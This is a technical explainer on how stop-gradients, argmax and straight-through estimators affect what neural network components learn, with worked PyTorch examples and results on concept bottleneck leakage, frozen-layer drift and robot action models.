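Peng and colleagues studied what happens to a component when a substitute gradient lets a later loss reach it. They connected a parser, which diagrams a sentence's grammar, to a second network that identifies how the words relate in meaning. In one version, the parser was already trained and stayed fixed. In the others, the two networks trained together, and the parser learned both from correct diagrams and from the second network's loss, which reached it through a substitute gradient.

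| Parser | Parser accuracy (development data) | F1 on the meaning task (test data) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 92.9 | 90.8 |
| Straight-through | 91.8 | 91.1 |
| SPIGOT | 92.5 | 91.6 |

Performance on the later task improved, but the parser got worse at parsing. Both effects are clearer in the 681 sentences for which the fixed parser and the one trained with SPIGOT disagreed. On those sentences, parsing accuracy fell from 91.3 to 89.6, while the score on meaning rose from 88.1 to 89.2. The later loss had changed the diagrams in ways that helped the second network. That is useful if the diagrams are only a means to an end, but it makes them less accurate as grammar. Letting the gradient through does not always help, though. In a second experiment, on the sentiment of movie reviews, the straight-through estimator reached 85.4%, slightly below the 85.7% of a system whose hidden parser was fixed.

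### Argmax in current systems

Designers of recent systems often want to train the scores behind an argmax or a threshold. A decision tree, for example, makes two hard choices at each branching point: which feature of the data to look at and which side of a threshold the value falls on. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) trains both with straight-through estimation. Its code computes a smooth value and subtracts the gap between that value and its rounded version, treating the gap as a constant. This looks different from the line above, but the arithmetic is the same.

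Marton also shows how a substitute gradient can recover some of the information that the hard step discards. The output of the forward pass depends only on which side of the threshold a value falls. If the backward pass uses the slope of an S-shaped curve, the gradient also depends on the value's distance from the threshold. Marton found that the choice of curve made no significant difference for single trees, but that groups of trees benefited substantially from a curve that is steep near the threshold and never quite flat further out.

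Huang (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing*, trains a network that sends each input along a path through a graph of small specialist networks. The network adds random noise to the scores before choosing, so that training explores different paths. It then makes a hard choice in the forward pass and uses the slope of a softmax in the backward pass. Together, these steps are known as straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. Marton argues against such noise for decision trees, where a random change at one branch disturbs everything below it, and reports that plain straight-through estimation consistently did better there.

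Language models use hard choices to save computation. *T-LoopFormer* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through the same block of layers up to eight times. A small router gives a probability for each number of passes, and a token continues only while the probability that it needs another pass is above 0.5. On average, tokens took 3.69 passes. Yu and colleagues use the straight-through estimator for this decision, in the same form as the line of code above. They also argue that the router would get a gradient without the estimator, because the probability is a smooth function of the router's scores. In their equations, however, the probability affects the model's output only through the threshold, so without the estimator the router's parameters would get no gradient from the task loss.

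An argmax thus blocks learning only if nobody has given it a substitute gradient, and a library function may contain one even though it returns an ordinary (1, 0, 0). To check, one can replace the consequent of the carry-over rule with the constant 0.2, so that no gradient arrives from that side, and compute the slope of the rule's loss with respect to the previous probability of "expensive". If the argmax does block the gradient, the slope is zero or PyTorch reports that there is no path. If the function contains a straight-through estimator that uses the probability as its soft value, the slope is 0.8.

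## What changes when back-propagation is stopped at a chosen subterm instead?

Argmax keeps the condition of the carry-over rule from learning by turning the tracker's probability into a 0 or a 1. A stop-gradient, the other remedy, prevents this learning without changing the probability. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for any value f in the network: SG(f) equals f in the forward pass and has a slope of 0 in the backward pass.

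A stop-gradient is an instruction to the software that computes the slopes. It leaves its input unchanged but makes the software use a slope of 0, whereas an ordinary function whose output always equals its input has a slope of 1. Differentiating the loss formula in the usual way therefore gives a different answer from the one training uses.

### A live copy and a held copy

Shen and colleagues recover the right answer by imagining two copies of the model with identical parameters. The live copy produces every value outside a stop-gradient, and the held copy produces every value inside one. They find a slope by nudging the live copy's parameters, keeping the held copy fixed, and seeing how much the loss changes.

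At x = 3, x × SG(x) equals 9. The gradient calculation holds SG(x) fixed at 3, so raising x to 3.01 gives 3.01 × 3 = 9.03. The increase is 3 times the change in x, so the slope is 3. Without the stop-gradient, both factors would change, giving 3.01 × 3.01 = 9.0601 and a slope of about 6.

For the rule "if X then Y" with a blocked condition, the loss is

X (held) × (1 − Y (live))

Suppose a parameter affects both X and Y. By the product rule, the full slope of the loss with respect to that parameter is

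(1 − Y) × (slope of X) − X × (slope of Y)

Holding X constant removes the first term and keeps the second. Shen and colleagues call the result a semi-gradient because it includes derivatives through only some of the places where the model appears in the loss. It is generally not the gradient of the original loss and may not be the gradient of any loss, which makes it harder to tell whether training will converge.

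The held copy stays fixed only while the software computes one update. The software then gives the copy the new parameters, so the condition's value can change at the next step.

### The code, and how it goes wrong

PyTorch calls the operation `detach` and JAX calls it `stop_gradient`. In PyTorch, the carry-over rule for expensive hotels needs only a few lines:

```
x = previous["expensive"]    # condition
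y = current["expensive"]     # consequent
rule_loss = x.detach() * (1 - y)
loss = task_loss + w * rule_loss
```

`detach` is easy to put in the wrong place. The table shows the slopes of the rule's loss for four versions of the third line, with X = 0.6 and Y = 0.2.

| Code for the rule's loss | Slope for X | Slope for Y |
|---|---|---|
| `x.detach() * (1 - y)` | 0 | −0.6 |
| `x * (1 - y.detach())` | 0.8 | 0 |
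| `(x * (1 - y)).detach()` | 0 | 0 |
| `x.detach()` on a line of its own, then `x * (1 - y)` | 0.8 | −0.6 |

All four versions give a loss of 0.48, so printing the loss won't reveal the mistake. The second version is the most harmful. It trains the tracker to lower its earlier, correct prediction and never to raise the later one, and the loss still goes down. In the third version the rule has no effect. PyTorch raises an error if the rule's loss is the only loss, but not if it is added to a task loss. The fourth version fails because `detach` returns a new value and does not alter `x`.

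A programmer can catch all three mistakes by treating x and y as separate inputs and computing both gradients in PyTorch, which should be 0 for x and −X for y. In the real tracker, x may still receive a nonzero gradient when the code is correct, because `detach` blocks only the path through the rule, and the recurrent component also links the previous prediction to the next one.

### One rule computed three ways

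Suppose "expensive" has only one competitor, so argmax picks it whenever its probability is above 0.5. Its probability is 0.2 in the next prediction and was either 0.6 or 0.4 in the previous one.

| How the rule uses the previous prediction | Loss at X = 0.6 | Slopes for X and Y | Loss at X = 0.4 | Slopes for X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, nothing blocked | 0.48 | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.32 | 0.8, −0.4 |
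| Probability with a stop-gradient | 0.48 | 0, −0.6 | 0.32 | 0, −0.4 |
| Argmax | 0.8 | 0, −1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

A stop-gradient and argmax both reduce the slope for X to zero. When the tracker's confidence in its previous prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.4, a stop-gradient reduces the slope for Y by a third, while argmax takes it from full strength to zero.

Which method is better depends on how well the tracker's probabilities match its accuracy. If the tracker is right about 60% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.6, a weaker push makes sense. If it is overconfident and nearly all its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the two methods barely differ. A designer can also combine them by multiplying `x.detach()` by a test for whether x is above 0.5. The push is then 0.6 when x is 0.6, and 0 when x is 0.5 or less.

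The difference in strength also affects the choice of the weight w, which mattered a great deal in Altszyler and colleagues' experiments. A w that suits argmax may be too small for a stop-gradient, because the same rule violations then produce a weaker training signal.

A stop-gradient keeps the original loss but ignores part of its slope, while argmax replaces the loss with a different one and follows the new loss's true slope. For example, if X rises from 0.6 to 0.61, the loss with a stop-gradient rises from 0.48 to 0.488, even though the slope used in training is 0. With argmax, the loss stays at 0.8, which agrees with its slope of 0.

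This makes the loss harder to interpret with a stop-gradient. If some other part of training lowers X from 0.6 to 0.3, the rule's loss halves while Y is still 0.2. A faster drop can also be a bad sign. Suppose training could adjust the two probabilities directly, with a step size of 0.1. Without a stop-gradient, X would become 0.52 and Y 0.26, and the loss would fall to 0.385. With one, X would stay at 0.6, Y would still become 0.26, and the loss would fall only to 0.444. The consequent improves equally in both cases, and the extra drop without the stop-gradient comes from lowering the probability of the condition.

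### Blocking as a setting

A system with many rules may need to stop back-propagation through some conditions and train others. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026) describes an engine that runs logic programs on graphics processors and can use a neural network as a predicate. When several rules have the same consequent, the engine combines them so that each rule that applies raises the consequent's probability. It learns a weight for each rule.

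A candidate rule in XLOG can include a gate, a small network that scores an object from its features and lets the rule apply only if the score passes a threshold. The threshold is a hard step, but a straight-through estimator lets the gate learn. The features usually come from another, larger network, and the engine detaches them by default. Training the rule therefore updates its weight and its gate but not the network that produced the features.

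Turning on a flag in a candidate rule removes the stop-gradient, so the rule also trains the feature network. Dubrovin and colleagues note that the values passed to the engine are the same whether the flag is on or off. The flag is set separately for each rule, so one rule can train a feature network while another uses the same features without training it. However, even one rule with the flag on can change the features that all the other rules receive.

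In other cases the whole purpose of a rule is to train its condition. Dubrovin and colleagues trained a network to predict whether two people in surveillance video are close together, without using distance labels. The network's only gradient came through rules such as "if two people are both active and close together, they are meeting", so a stop-gradient on the condition would have kept it from learning. The rules reached an average F1 of 0.828 with the learned predicate and 0.790 with a hand-set distance threshold.

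That is weak evidence for the learned predicate, because the whole gain came from one of three test splits and the video collection contains duplicated footage. When Dubrovin and colleagues removed the duplicates and kept each scene on one side of the split, the rules they learned with the hand-set threshold correctly identified no meeting frames.

### A blocked value can still carry information

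In the rule's loss, X only sets how strongly training adjusts Y. If a later part of the network instead takes the protected value as an input, a stop-gradient keeps that part from changing the value. The later part can still learn to use everything the value contains, including information the designer did not mean to pass on.

Concept bottleneck models are a good test of this. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) studies networks with two parts. The first predicts named concepts from an image, such as the color of a bird's wing, and the second predicts a label, such as the species, from the concept values alone. A person can see which concepts led to a label and correct any that are wrong.

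This works only if the concept values mean what their names suggest. Leakage occurs when the values contain information about the label that the concepts themselves do not. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumor looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. The model may learn to encode that information in the value for "aggressive". If a doctor then corrects this value, the recommendation changes in a way unrelated to how aggressive the tumor is.

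Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. These methods differ from one another in the same respects as the versions of the rule above.

| Training | Can the label loss change the concept predictor? | What the label predictor learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | Predicted concepts |
| Sequential | No | Predicted concepts |
| Independent | No | True concept labels |

Sequential training keeps the label loss from changing the first part of the model, much as a stop-gradient on the concept values would, but the first part finishes learning before the second begins. The concept values can be soft, such as 0.6, or hard, meaning that the model rounds them to 0 or 1, much as argmax makes the condition of a rule either true or false.

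### Blocking the gradient reduces leakage but doesn't end it

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from a single concept at a time. One concept says only so much about the grade, so a model that does better than the true concept allows must be getting information from somewhere else. They repeated this for ten concepts. Averaged over the ten, the typical error in the grade was:

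- joint training: 0.47
- sequential training: 0.64
- independent training: 0.68
- the true concept value: 0.69

Joint training beat the true concept by 0.22, so its concept values must have held a lot of extra information. Sequential training beat the true concept by about 0.05, so blocking the label loss removed roughly four fifths of the advantage in this task.

The remainder can be much larger. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to answer two questions about handwritten digits, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", on images that contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell from its two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The second network was right 69% of the time, though it should have done no better than chance.

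No label loss had reached the first network, so nothing had trained it to encode information about odd and even digits in its scores. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Different digits lie at different distances, so the scores carry some information about which digit it is. Even with a stop-gradient, a later network can therefore learn to treat probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04 differently, although both mean "almost certainly not a 4".

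How much extra information passes through the predicted concepts depends on details that have little to do with the concepts. In an artificial task by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. With predicted concepts and sequential training, accuracy was 95.9% when the first network output unrestricted numbers and 89.5% when a final step mapped them into the range from 0 to 1. A network that used the original data directly reached 99.3%.

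*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as a compromise that mitigates leakage. This fits both sets of results, because blocking the gradient stops the label loss from adding information to the concepts but does not affect information already there.

### Rounding closes more of the leak, at a price

A hard concept has only two possible values, so it can't record small differences in confidence. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts contained no information about the label. A model with soft concepts still classified the data with high accuracy. With hard concepts, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as it should when a model can only guess between two labels.

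*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) provides a similar test on real images. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer carry information about the image or its label, and retrains each model. A model with hard concepts then stays near chance. A model with continuous concept values, built without human concept labels, remains almost as accurate as before, so its accuracy can't depend on the concepts being correct.

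Even hard concepts let through a surprising amount of information when there are many of them. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by dividing the space of digit images at random, then used them to predict whether a digit was odd or even. The images contained equal numbers of 0s, 1s, 6s and 7s, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy, hard (%) | Accuracy, soft (%) |
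|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 5 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

The hard concepts here were the true answers, not rounded predictions, so their accuracy isn't leakage in the strict sense. It does show that a yes-or-no value limits only the information in each separate concept, and ten such values together can distinguish 1,024 groups of images.

Rounding lowers accuracy. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues) compared soft and hard models on three image datasets, as a baseline for its own method.

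| Images | Accuracy, soft (%) | Accuracy, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 75.2 | 63.6 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 88.8 | 83.0 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 55.4 | 47.4 |

Leakage explains only part of these gaps of 6 to 12 points. A probability of 0.6 also reflects uncertainty about the concept, which rounding discards. The 2022 experiments suggest that combining hard concepts with Monte Carlo dropout can keep some of this uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off to see how much its answers vary. The combination improved accuracy on data with ambiguous concepts, and accuracy stayed near 0.5 where the concepts were uninformative.

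Correction also works better with hard concepts. When Vemuri and colleagues corrected the most misleading concepts for a bird and the model then predicted the right species, its confidence in that species rose by an average of 0.31 with hard concepts and 0.21 with soft ones.

A model's accuracy can completely hide leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models jointly on pictures of simple shapes, one with ten times as much weight on the concept loss as the other. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. Parisini and colleagues then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should have made no difference. The model with more weight on the concept loss was unaffected, but the accuracy of the other fell 67 points below that of a label predictor trained on the true concepts.

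To measure leakage directly, they compute how much information a learned concept contains about the label, subtract the amount that the true concept contains, and divide by the total uncertainty about the label:

leakage = (I(learned concept, label) − I(true concept, label)) / H(label)

I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A negative result is set to 0. Independently trained hard models scored about zero on every data set. In jointly trained soft models, more weight on the concepts reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

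### Giving the extra information its own channel

A model needs leakage to be accurate if its named concepts don't contain enough information to determine the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this is usually the case in practice, and that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

The evidence comes from bird images with only 22 named concepts. One model also had 500 unnamed values that its label predictor could use freely, and its training included a loss that measured how well it predicted the species when given the true concepts. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra values. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, and their label predictors relied on much the same concepts. For each species, Espinosa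 Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting values shared an average of 4.5.

In a model like this, a stop-gradient can protect the named concepts while the unnamed values learn. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses one to address a weakness in Espinosa Zarlenga's approach, whose loss covers only the case in which a person corrects every concept. People usually correct only a few. With that loss alone, 91.2% of the correction sequences tested on bird images at some point made the prediction worse than it was with no corrections.

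They therefore add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the label loss:

penalty = larger of 0 and (loss after the correction − loss before it)

The model could reduce this penalty by changing its concept predictions, even if that made them less accurate. To prevent that, Verghese and colleagues put a stop-gradient on the concept values only within the penalty. The concept loss and the ordinary label loss can still train the concepts, while the penalty trains the label predictor and the unnamed values. The share of sequences with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and species accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 78.1%.

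In simulated data, the penalty did not change the error in the concept predictions. On the bird images, adding the penalty reduced that error from 0.156 to 0.146, so the stop-gradient evidently did not hold the concept predictions fixed. This is probably because the same encoder produces both the concepts and the unnamed values, and the penalty can still train the encoder through the unnamed values.

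*AC-MIL* (2026) presents a model for judging the quality of heart scans. To prevent leakage, the model puts a stop-gradient on three groups of named concepts and leaves a fourth, unnamed group open. The paper states that the loss for the final quality score can't directly change the parts that compute the named concepts, but that through the unnamed group it still changes the layers that supply all four groups with their input.

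## Does a component stay the same once its gradient is blocked?

Usually not. A stop-gradient or an argmax removes one path by which a loss can change a component, but the component still changes if it shares trainable parameters with something that keeps learning. A network with a single parameter, w, is enough to show this. Let it compute both sides of a rule:

X = σ(w), Y = σ(w − 2)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its slope at any point is σ × (1 − σ). With w = 1, the condition X is 0.731, the consequent Y is 0.269, and both have a slope of 0.197 with respect to w. The slope of the rule's loss, X(1 − Y), is

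(1 − Y) × 0.197 − X × 0.197 = 0.144 − 0.144 = 0

The table shows one update with a step size of 1, where argmax means a test for whether X is above 0.5. With nothing blocked, the push to lower X and the push to raise Y cancel exactly, so w doesn't change. A stop-gradient on X removes the push to lower X and leaves −0.144.

| How the rule uses X | Slope for w | New w | New X | New Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
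| Nothing blocked | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Stop-gradient | −0.144 | 1.144 | 0.758 | 0.298 |
| Argmax | −0.197 | 1.197 | 0.768 | 0.309 |

In this example, X moves only because of the stop-gradient that was supposed to protect it. Argmax moves X further because its output of 1 pushes Y harder than 0.731 does. If training continues, w rises at every step, and X and Y both approach 1.

The output of argmax stays at 1 throughout, which hides the change. In other cases, the output can flip. Suppose w starts at 0 and X is σ(0.1 − w), so raising w lowers X. X starts at 0.525, and argmax gives 1. One update raises w to 0.105 and lowers X to 0.499. Argmax now gives 0, so the rule no longer applies to this example.

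For small steps with a stop-gradient, the change in a network with many parameters is roughly

change in X = step size × X × (sum over all parameters of slope of X × slope of Y)

In the first example this gives 0.028, close to the actual rise of 0.027. The sum is zero if no trainable parameter affects both X and Y. Otherwise X can rise or fall, depending on whether the parameter changes that raise Y mostly raise or lower X.

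### The tracker's earlier prediction

The dialogue tracker computes both sides of the carry-over rule with the same set of parameters. Altszyler and colleagues don't report how the condition changed during training, so what follows is an inference from the architecture.

When a user asks for an expensive hotel and then mentions something else, the rule trains the tracker to raise its score for "expensive" after the second message. Training could do this by strengthening the tracker's memory of earlier turns, as intended. It could also raise the score on every message, even when the user never mentions a price. This would raise many of the predictions that serve as conditions, and because the training data has no price labels, little would lower them again.

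The keyword rule and the labels for other slots, such as areas or train times, can move the same predictions too.

Some of this change is desirable, and a stop-gradient does stop the rule from pushing directly against a correct first prediction. But a stop-gradient is the wrong tool if the condition must not change, for instance because a person has checked it or another program relies on it.

### Holding the condition still

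One solution is to give the two sides separate parameters. If X is σ(u) and Y is σ(v − 2), a stop-gradient on X prevents this loss from changing u, so X stays at 0.731 while Y learns. The two sides must not share trainable parameters at any layer, so putting two output layers on top of one shared trainable network isn't enough.

Freezing must also cover every parameter that X uses. In the one-parameter network, freezing w keeps X unchanged but also stops Y from learning. A designer who freezes a shared network must therefore add new parameters so that the consequent can still learn.

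The designer can also save a copy of the network and use the copy's output as the predicate. If the copy keeps w at 1, the rule's condition stays at 0.731 however far the live w rises. The live network's value of X still changes, so the copy fixes only the value used in the rule's condition. This requires memory for a second network and an extra run on each example, unless the designer computes the copy's outputs once and stores them. The timing of the copy also matters, because the outputs of a tracker copied before training would carry no information about prices.

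### Changes that need no gradient

A parameter with a gradient of zero can still change, because the optimizer, the program that applies the updates, often uses more than the current gradient. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. With a step size of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, the common optimizer AdamW shrinks a parameter by a millionth per step, or about 10% over 100,000 steps. Momentum adds a share of the previous step to each new one. If that share is 0.9 and the gradient drops to zero partway through training, the parameter still moves a total of nine times the length of its last step before the drop.

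Whether this happens in PyTorch depends on how the designer blocked the gradient. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, optimizers take a step when a gradient is 0 but skip the parameter when the gradient is missing. Rounding passes back a gradient of zero, so a parameter behind it can keep decaying. `detach` removes the gradient's path, so a parameter with no other path gets no gradient and doesn't change. With methods that set gradients to zero for chosen training data, parameters can also keep decaying.

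Networks also store numbers that aren't parameters. Batch normalization, a common step in image networks, rescales values using their mean and variance and keeps running averages of both for later use. These averages keep updating in training mode even when the layer's parameters are frozen, according to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *BatchNorm with requires_grad=False and training=True in Validation*. By default, each batch replaces a tenth of the running average, so after 20 batches the original statistics make up about 12% of it. ResNet-18 contains many such layers, so switching off the gradients of its old layers does not by itself keep them the same.

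The remedy is to put the frozen part into evaluation mode, which PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* describes as entirely separate from switching off gradients. Calling `model.train()` on the whole network puts the frozen part back into training mode, so the programmer has to restore evaluation mode after each such call.

### Frozen parameters with changing inputs

Suppose a frozen output layer takes two features as input, one for beaks and one for wings, and labels the first "beak". If training swaps the two features in the layers below, the output layer will label wings as beaks, even though its own parameters haven't changed.

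*LACE* (2026), which adapts an image model for robots, notes that rotating a whole set of features preserves the relations among them, and therefore their quality, but shifts every individual vector. Models built on the old features may then need retraining that takes a lot of compute. *DuoCL* (2026) describes a repair that takes less compute, for a classifier that sits on a changing network. The method keeps some old examples, compares their features before and after an update, estimates the transformation between the two, and applies it to the classifier's stored statistics.

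Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, tested how much changes to frozen units' inputs matter. The first experiment used VGG-8, a small image network that could already recognize everyday objects. Aguilar froze 70% of its units, trained the rest to read digits, and repeated this with 20 combinations of random seed and object classes. In one version, Aguilar cut every connection from a trainable unit into a frozen one, so the trainable units could not affect the frozen units' inputs.

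When Aguilar cut the connections and chose which units to freeze by how much they contributed to the network, accuracy on the original objects was 57.3%, compared with 32.6% after gentle training of the whole network. The network with frozen units reached about 81% accuracy on the new digits. When Aguilar left the connections in place, freezing units chosen by contribution preserved less of the old ability than freezing a random selection.

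Language models are harder to divide this way because each layer reads from and adds to a shared set of values called the residual stream. Aguilar taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, at a learning rate high enough to risk damaging its old abilities. Aguilar measured those abilities by the model's lowest score on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25.

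| What Aguilar froze | Old abilities | New facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.577 | |
| Nothing | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention layers | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and a random 35% of feed-forward weights | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and 35% of feed-forward weights, chosen to limit drift | 0.502 | 0.990 |

Freezing more weights helped, and so did choosing them well, but no version kept the original score. Aguilar also traced the sources of the changes in a set of frozen units. About 49% came from attention layers, 27% from trainable feed-forward units, and 24% from other frozen units, whose outputs had changed because their inputs had.

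Adding new units to a fully frozen network worked much better. In an image model that learned to recognize three-dimensional shapes, this kept image accuracy at 0.725, compared with 0.728 before training. Freezing only attention and a chosen 35% of the feed-forward weights let image accuracy fall to 0.440. Accuracy on the new task was nearly as high with the added units (0.868) as with partial freezing (0.882).

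### Knowledge insulation in robot models

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Its designers usually start with a backbone, a large model trained on images and text from the web. They attach a smaller network, called the action expert, which takes the backbone's internal values as input and outputs movements. The expert starts with random parameters, and its gradients may damage what the backbone learned from the web data.

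Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, block those gradients. The two networks have separate parameters and meet only in the attention layers. There the expert compares its queries, Q, with the backbone's keys, K, to decide how much weight to give each of the backbone's values, V. Leaving out the expert's attention to itself, the insulated version is:

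weights = softmax(Q (expert) × SG(K (backbone)))

result = weights × SG(V (backbone))

With both stop-gradients in place, no gradient from the expert's loss reaches any backbone parameter. They protect the backbone from this one loss as completely as freezing would, whereas a stop-gradient could not protect the dialogue tracker that completely.

The backbone still changes because Driess and colleagues simultaneously train it on general images and text and on predicting the robot's movements as discrete tokens. They argue that blocking the expert's gradient makes sense only if the backbone is trained to predict these movements, since training on web data did not give it the knowledge a robot needs. When they froze the backbone completely, performance was 0%.

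When putting objects into a drawer, the insulated model followed instructions better than the same model without the stop-gradient. When clearing a table, the version without it also followed instructions well, provided its training included general images and text. These comparisons rest on ten attempts per task. The paper also reports that an earlier model called π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps, but this difference reflects more than insulation, because π0 also lacked the movement tokens and the web data.

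Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, tested the effect of the stop-gradient alone on a two-armed robot, with 150 attempts per model over six tasks. All the models trained on movement tokens, and some also learned to predict the next small step of a task in words. With the stop-gradient, the success rate rose from 24.7% to 28.0% for models with this extra training and from 17.3% to 26.0% for models without it. Each rate has a standard error of three to four points, so the first gain could easily be chance and the second is only suggestive.

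*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes the evidence on whether a backbone's knowledge survives robot training as thin overall, and calls the result of Driess and colleagues the clearest controlled evidence. A larger controlled comparison by Hancock, Li and colleagues, *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026), suggests the opposite of that result. They varied the stop-gradient and the movement tokens independently and kept general image and text training in every version. They tested driving on 827 simulated scenes, and manipulation on three simulated tasks with two families of models.

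| Test | Tokens, blocked | Tokens, open | No tokens, blocked | No tokens, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, share of route completed | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
| Manipulation progress, π0.5 rebuilt | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| Manipulation progress, MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

Letting the gradient through helped in every row, especially when the backbone had no movement tokens to learn from. Hancock and colleagues also had an automated judge compare the driving models' written explanations with reference answers, which roughly indicates whether the backbone's language had suffered. With movement tokens, 64.7% of explanations passed when the gradient was blocked and 64.9% when it wasn't. Blocking the gradient had no visible benefit there, perhaps because the general training already preserved the language, or because the backbone was changing anyway.

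This doesn't settle the matter for real robots. Hancock and colleagues trained each version only once, and training the backbone on its own before adding the expert made the driving scores with tokens almost equal (0.648 with the gradient blocked and 0.646 with it open). In some versions with tokens, opening the gradient coincided with more at-fault collisions. Still, their results make it hard to defend insulation as a default. Driess and colleagues and Choghari and colleagues measured how well robots performed, which is only indirect evidence of how much the backbone had changed.

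### A test for drift

A direct measurement is cheap. Before training, choose a fixed batch of examples and record the protected component's output, its inputs, its parameters and any stored statistics. Then train normally for a few hundred steps and compare:

```
model.eval()
with torch.no_grad():
    before = condition(batch).clone()

# train as usual, with model.train()

model.eval()
with torch.no_grad():
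    after = condition(batch)
print((after - before).abs().max())
```

For the one-parameter network, a single step with a stop-gradient on X prints about 0.027. If the output has changed, the other records help locate the cause:

- If the parameters differ, some loss still reaches them, or weight decay or momentum is moving them. Training with the rule's loss alone, and then with decay and momentum switched off, separates these causes.
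- If only the stored statistics differ, a normalization layer is still in training mode.
- If neither differs, the inputs have changed. Feeding the recorded inputs back into the component should reproduce the old output exactly.

The programmer should compare parameters bit for bit, as Aguilar does, and run the test at full numerical precision. Low-precision formats round small updates away, so a weight can look frozen even though its gradient isn't blocked. Aguilar estimates that one such format would discard typical updates to about 35% of the feed-forward weights at the learning rate in the Qwen3-1.7B experiment.

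## What does the network fail to learn when a rule's condition is fixed?

If the block works, a rule no longer trains its own condition, so training can correct a failed rule only by raising the truth value of its consequent. This corresponds to modus ponens, which infers that the consequent is true because the condition is true. The network no longer gets the correction that corresponds to modus tollens, which lowers the condition's truth value because the consequent is false.

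When a network reports a non-black raven, the error may be in either label. If the picture shows a raven in odd light, raising the score for "black" is the right correction, and blocking does no harm. If the picture shows a seagull, the rule can no longer correct "raven" and raises the score for "black" instead. How much harm blocking does therefore depends on how often the condition is wrong.

### An experiment with pairs of digits

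Van Krieken and colleagues measured how often each side is wrong in a network that reads handwritten digits. They gave it labels for 1% of the images and rules for the rest. Besides naming the digit in each image, the network judges whether two images, x and y, show the same digit. Three kinds of rule connect these judgments:

- Pair rule: if x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y show the same digit.
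- Transfer rule: if x is a zero, and x and y show the same digit, then y is a zero.
- Symmetry rule: if x and y show the same digit, then so do y and x.

The pair and transfer rules also exist for each of the other nine digits.

The experiment compares several formulas for "if", including two that differ in whether the condition can learn. Both give a truth of 1 when the condition X is no larger than the consequent Y. When X is larger, they give:

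| Formula | Truth of the rule | Its slope for X | Its slope for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − X + Y | −1 | 1 |
| Gödel | Y | 0 | 1 |

The network read 96.0% of the test digits correctly with the Łukasiewicz formula and 90.5% with the Gödel formula. A network trained on the labels alone reached 95.2%, so the rules improved accuracy when both sides could learn and reduced it when only the consequent could. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) reports similar results from earlier runs: 97.0% with Łukasiewicz, 90.6% with Gödel and 95.0% with labels alone.

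Van Krieken and colleagues hid most of the labels from the network and used them to check its updates. An update is correct if it lowers a condition that is false or raises a consequent that is true. The table weights each update by its size.

| Formula for "if" | Accuracy (%) | Share of push going to the consequent (%) | Consequent push that was right (%) | Condition push that was right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
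| Gödel | 90.5 | 100 | 5 | no push |
| Goguen | 93.6 | 99 | 0 | 87 |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0 | 50 | 7 | 93 |
| Larger of 1 − X and Y | 95.7 | 8 | 82 | 98 |
| Product rule, 1 − X(1 − Y) | 96.3 | 9 | 73 | 98 |

The two formulas that sent nearly all of the gradient to the consequent were the only two in the table that did worse than training on labels alone.

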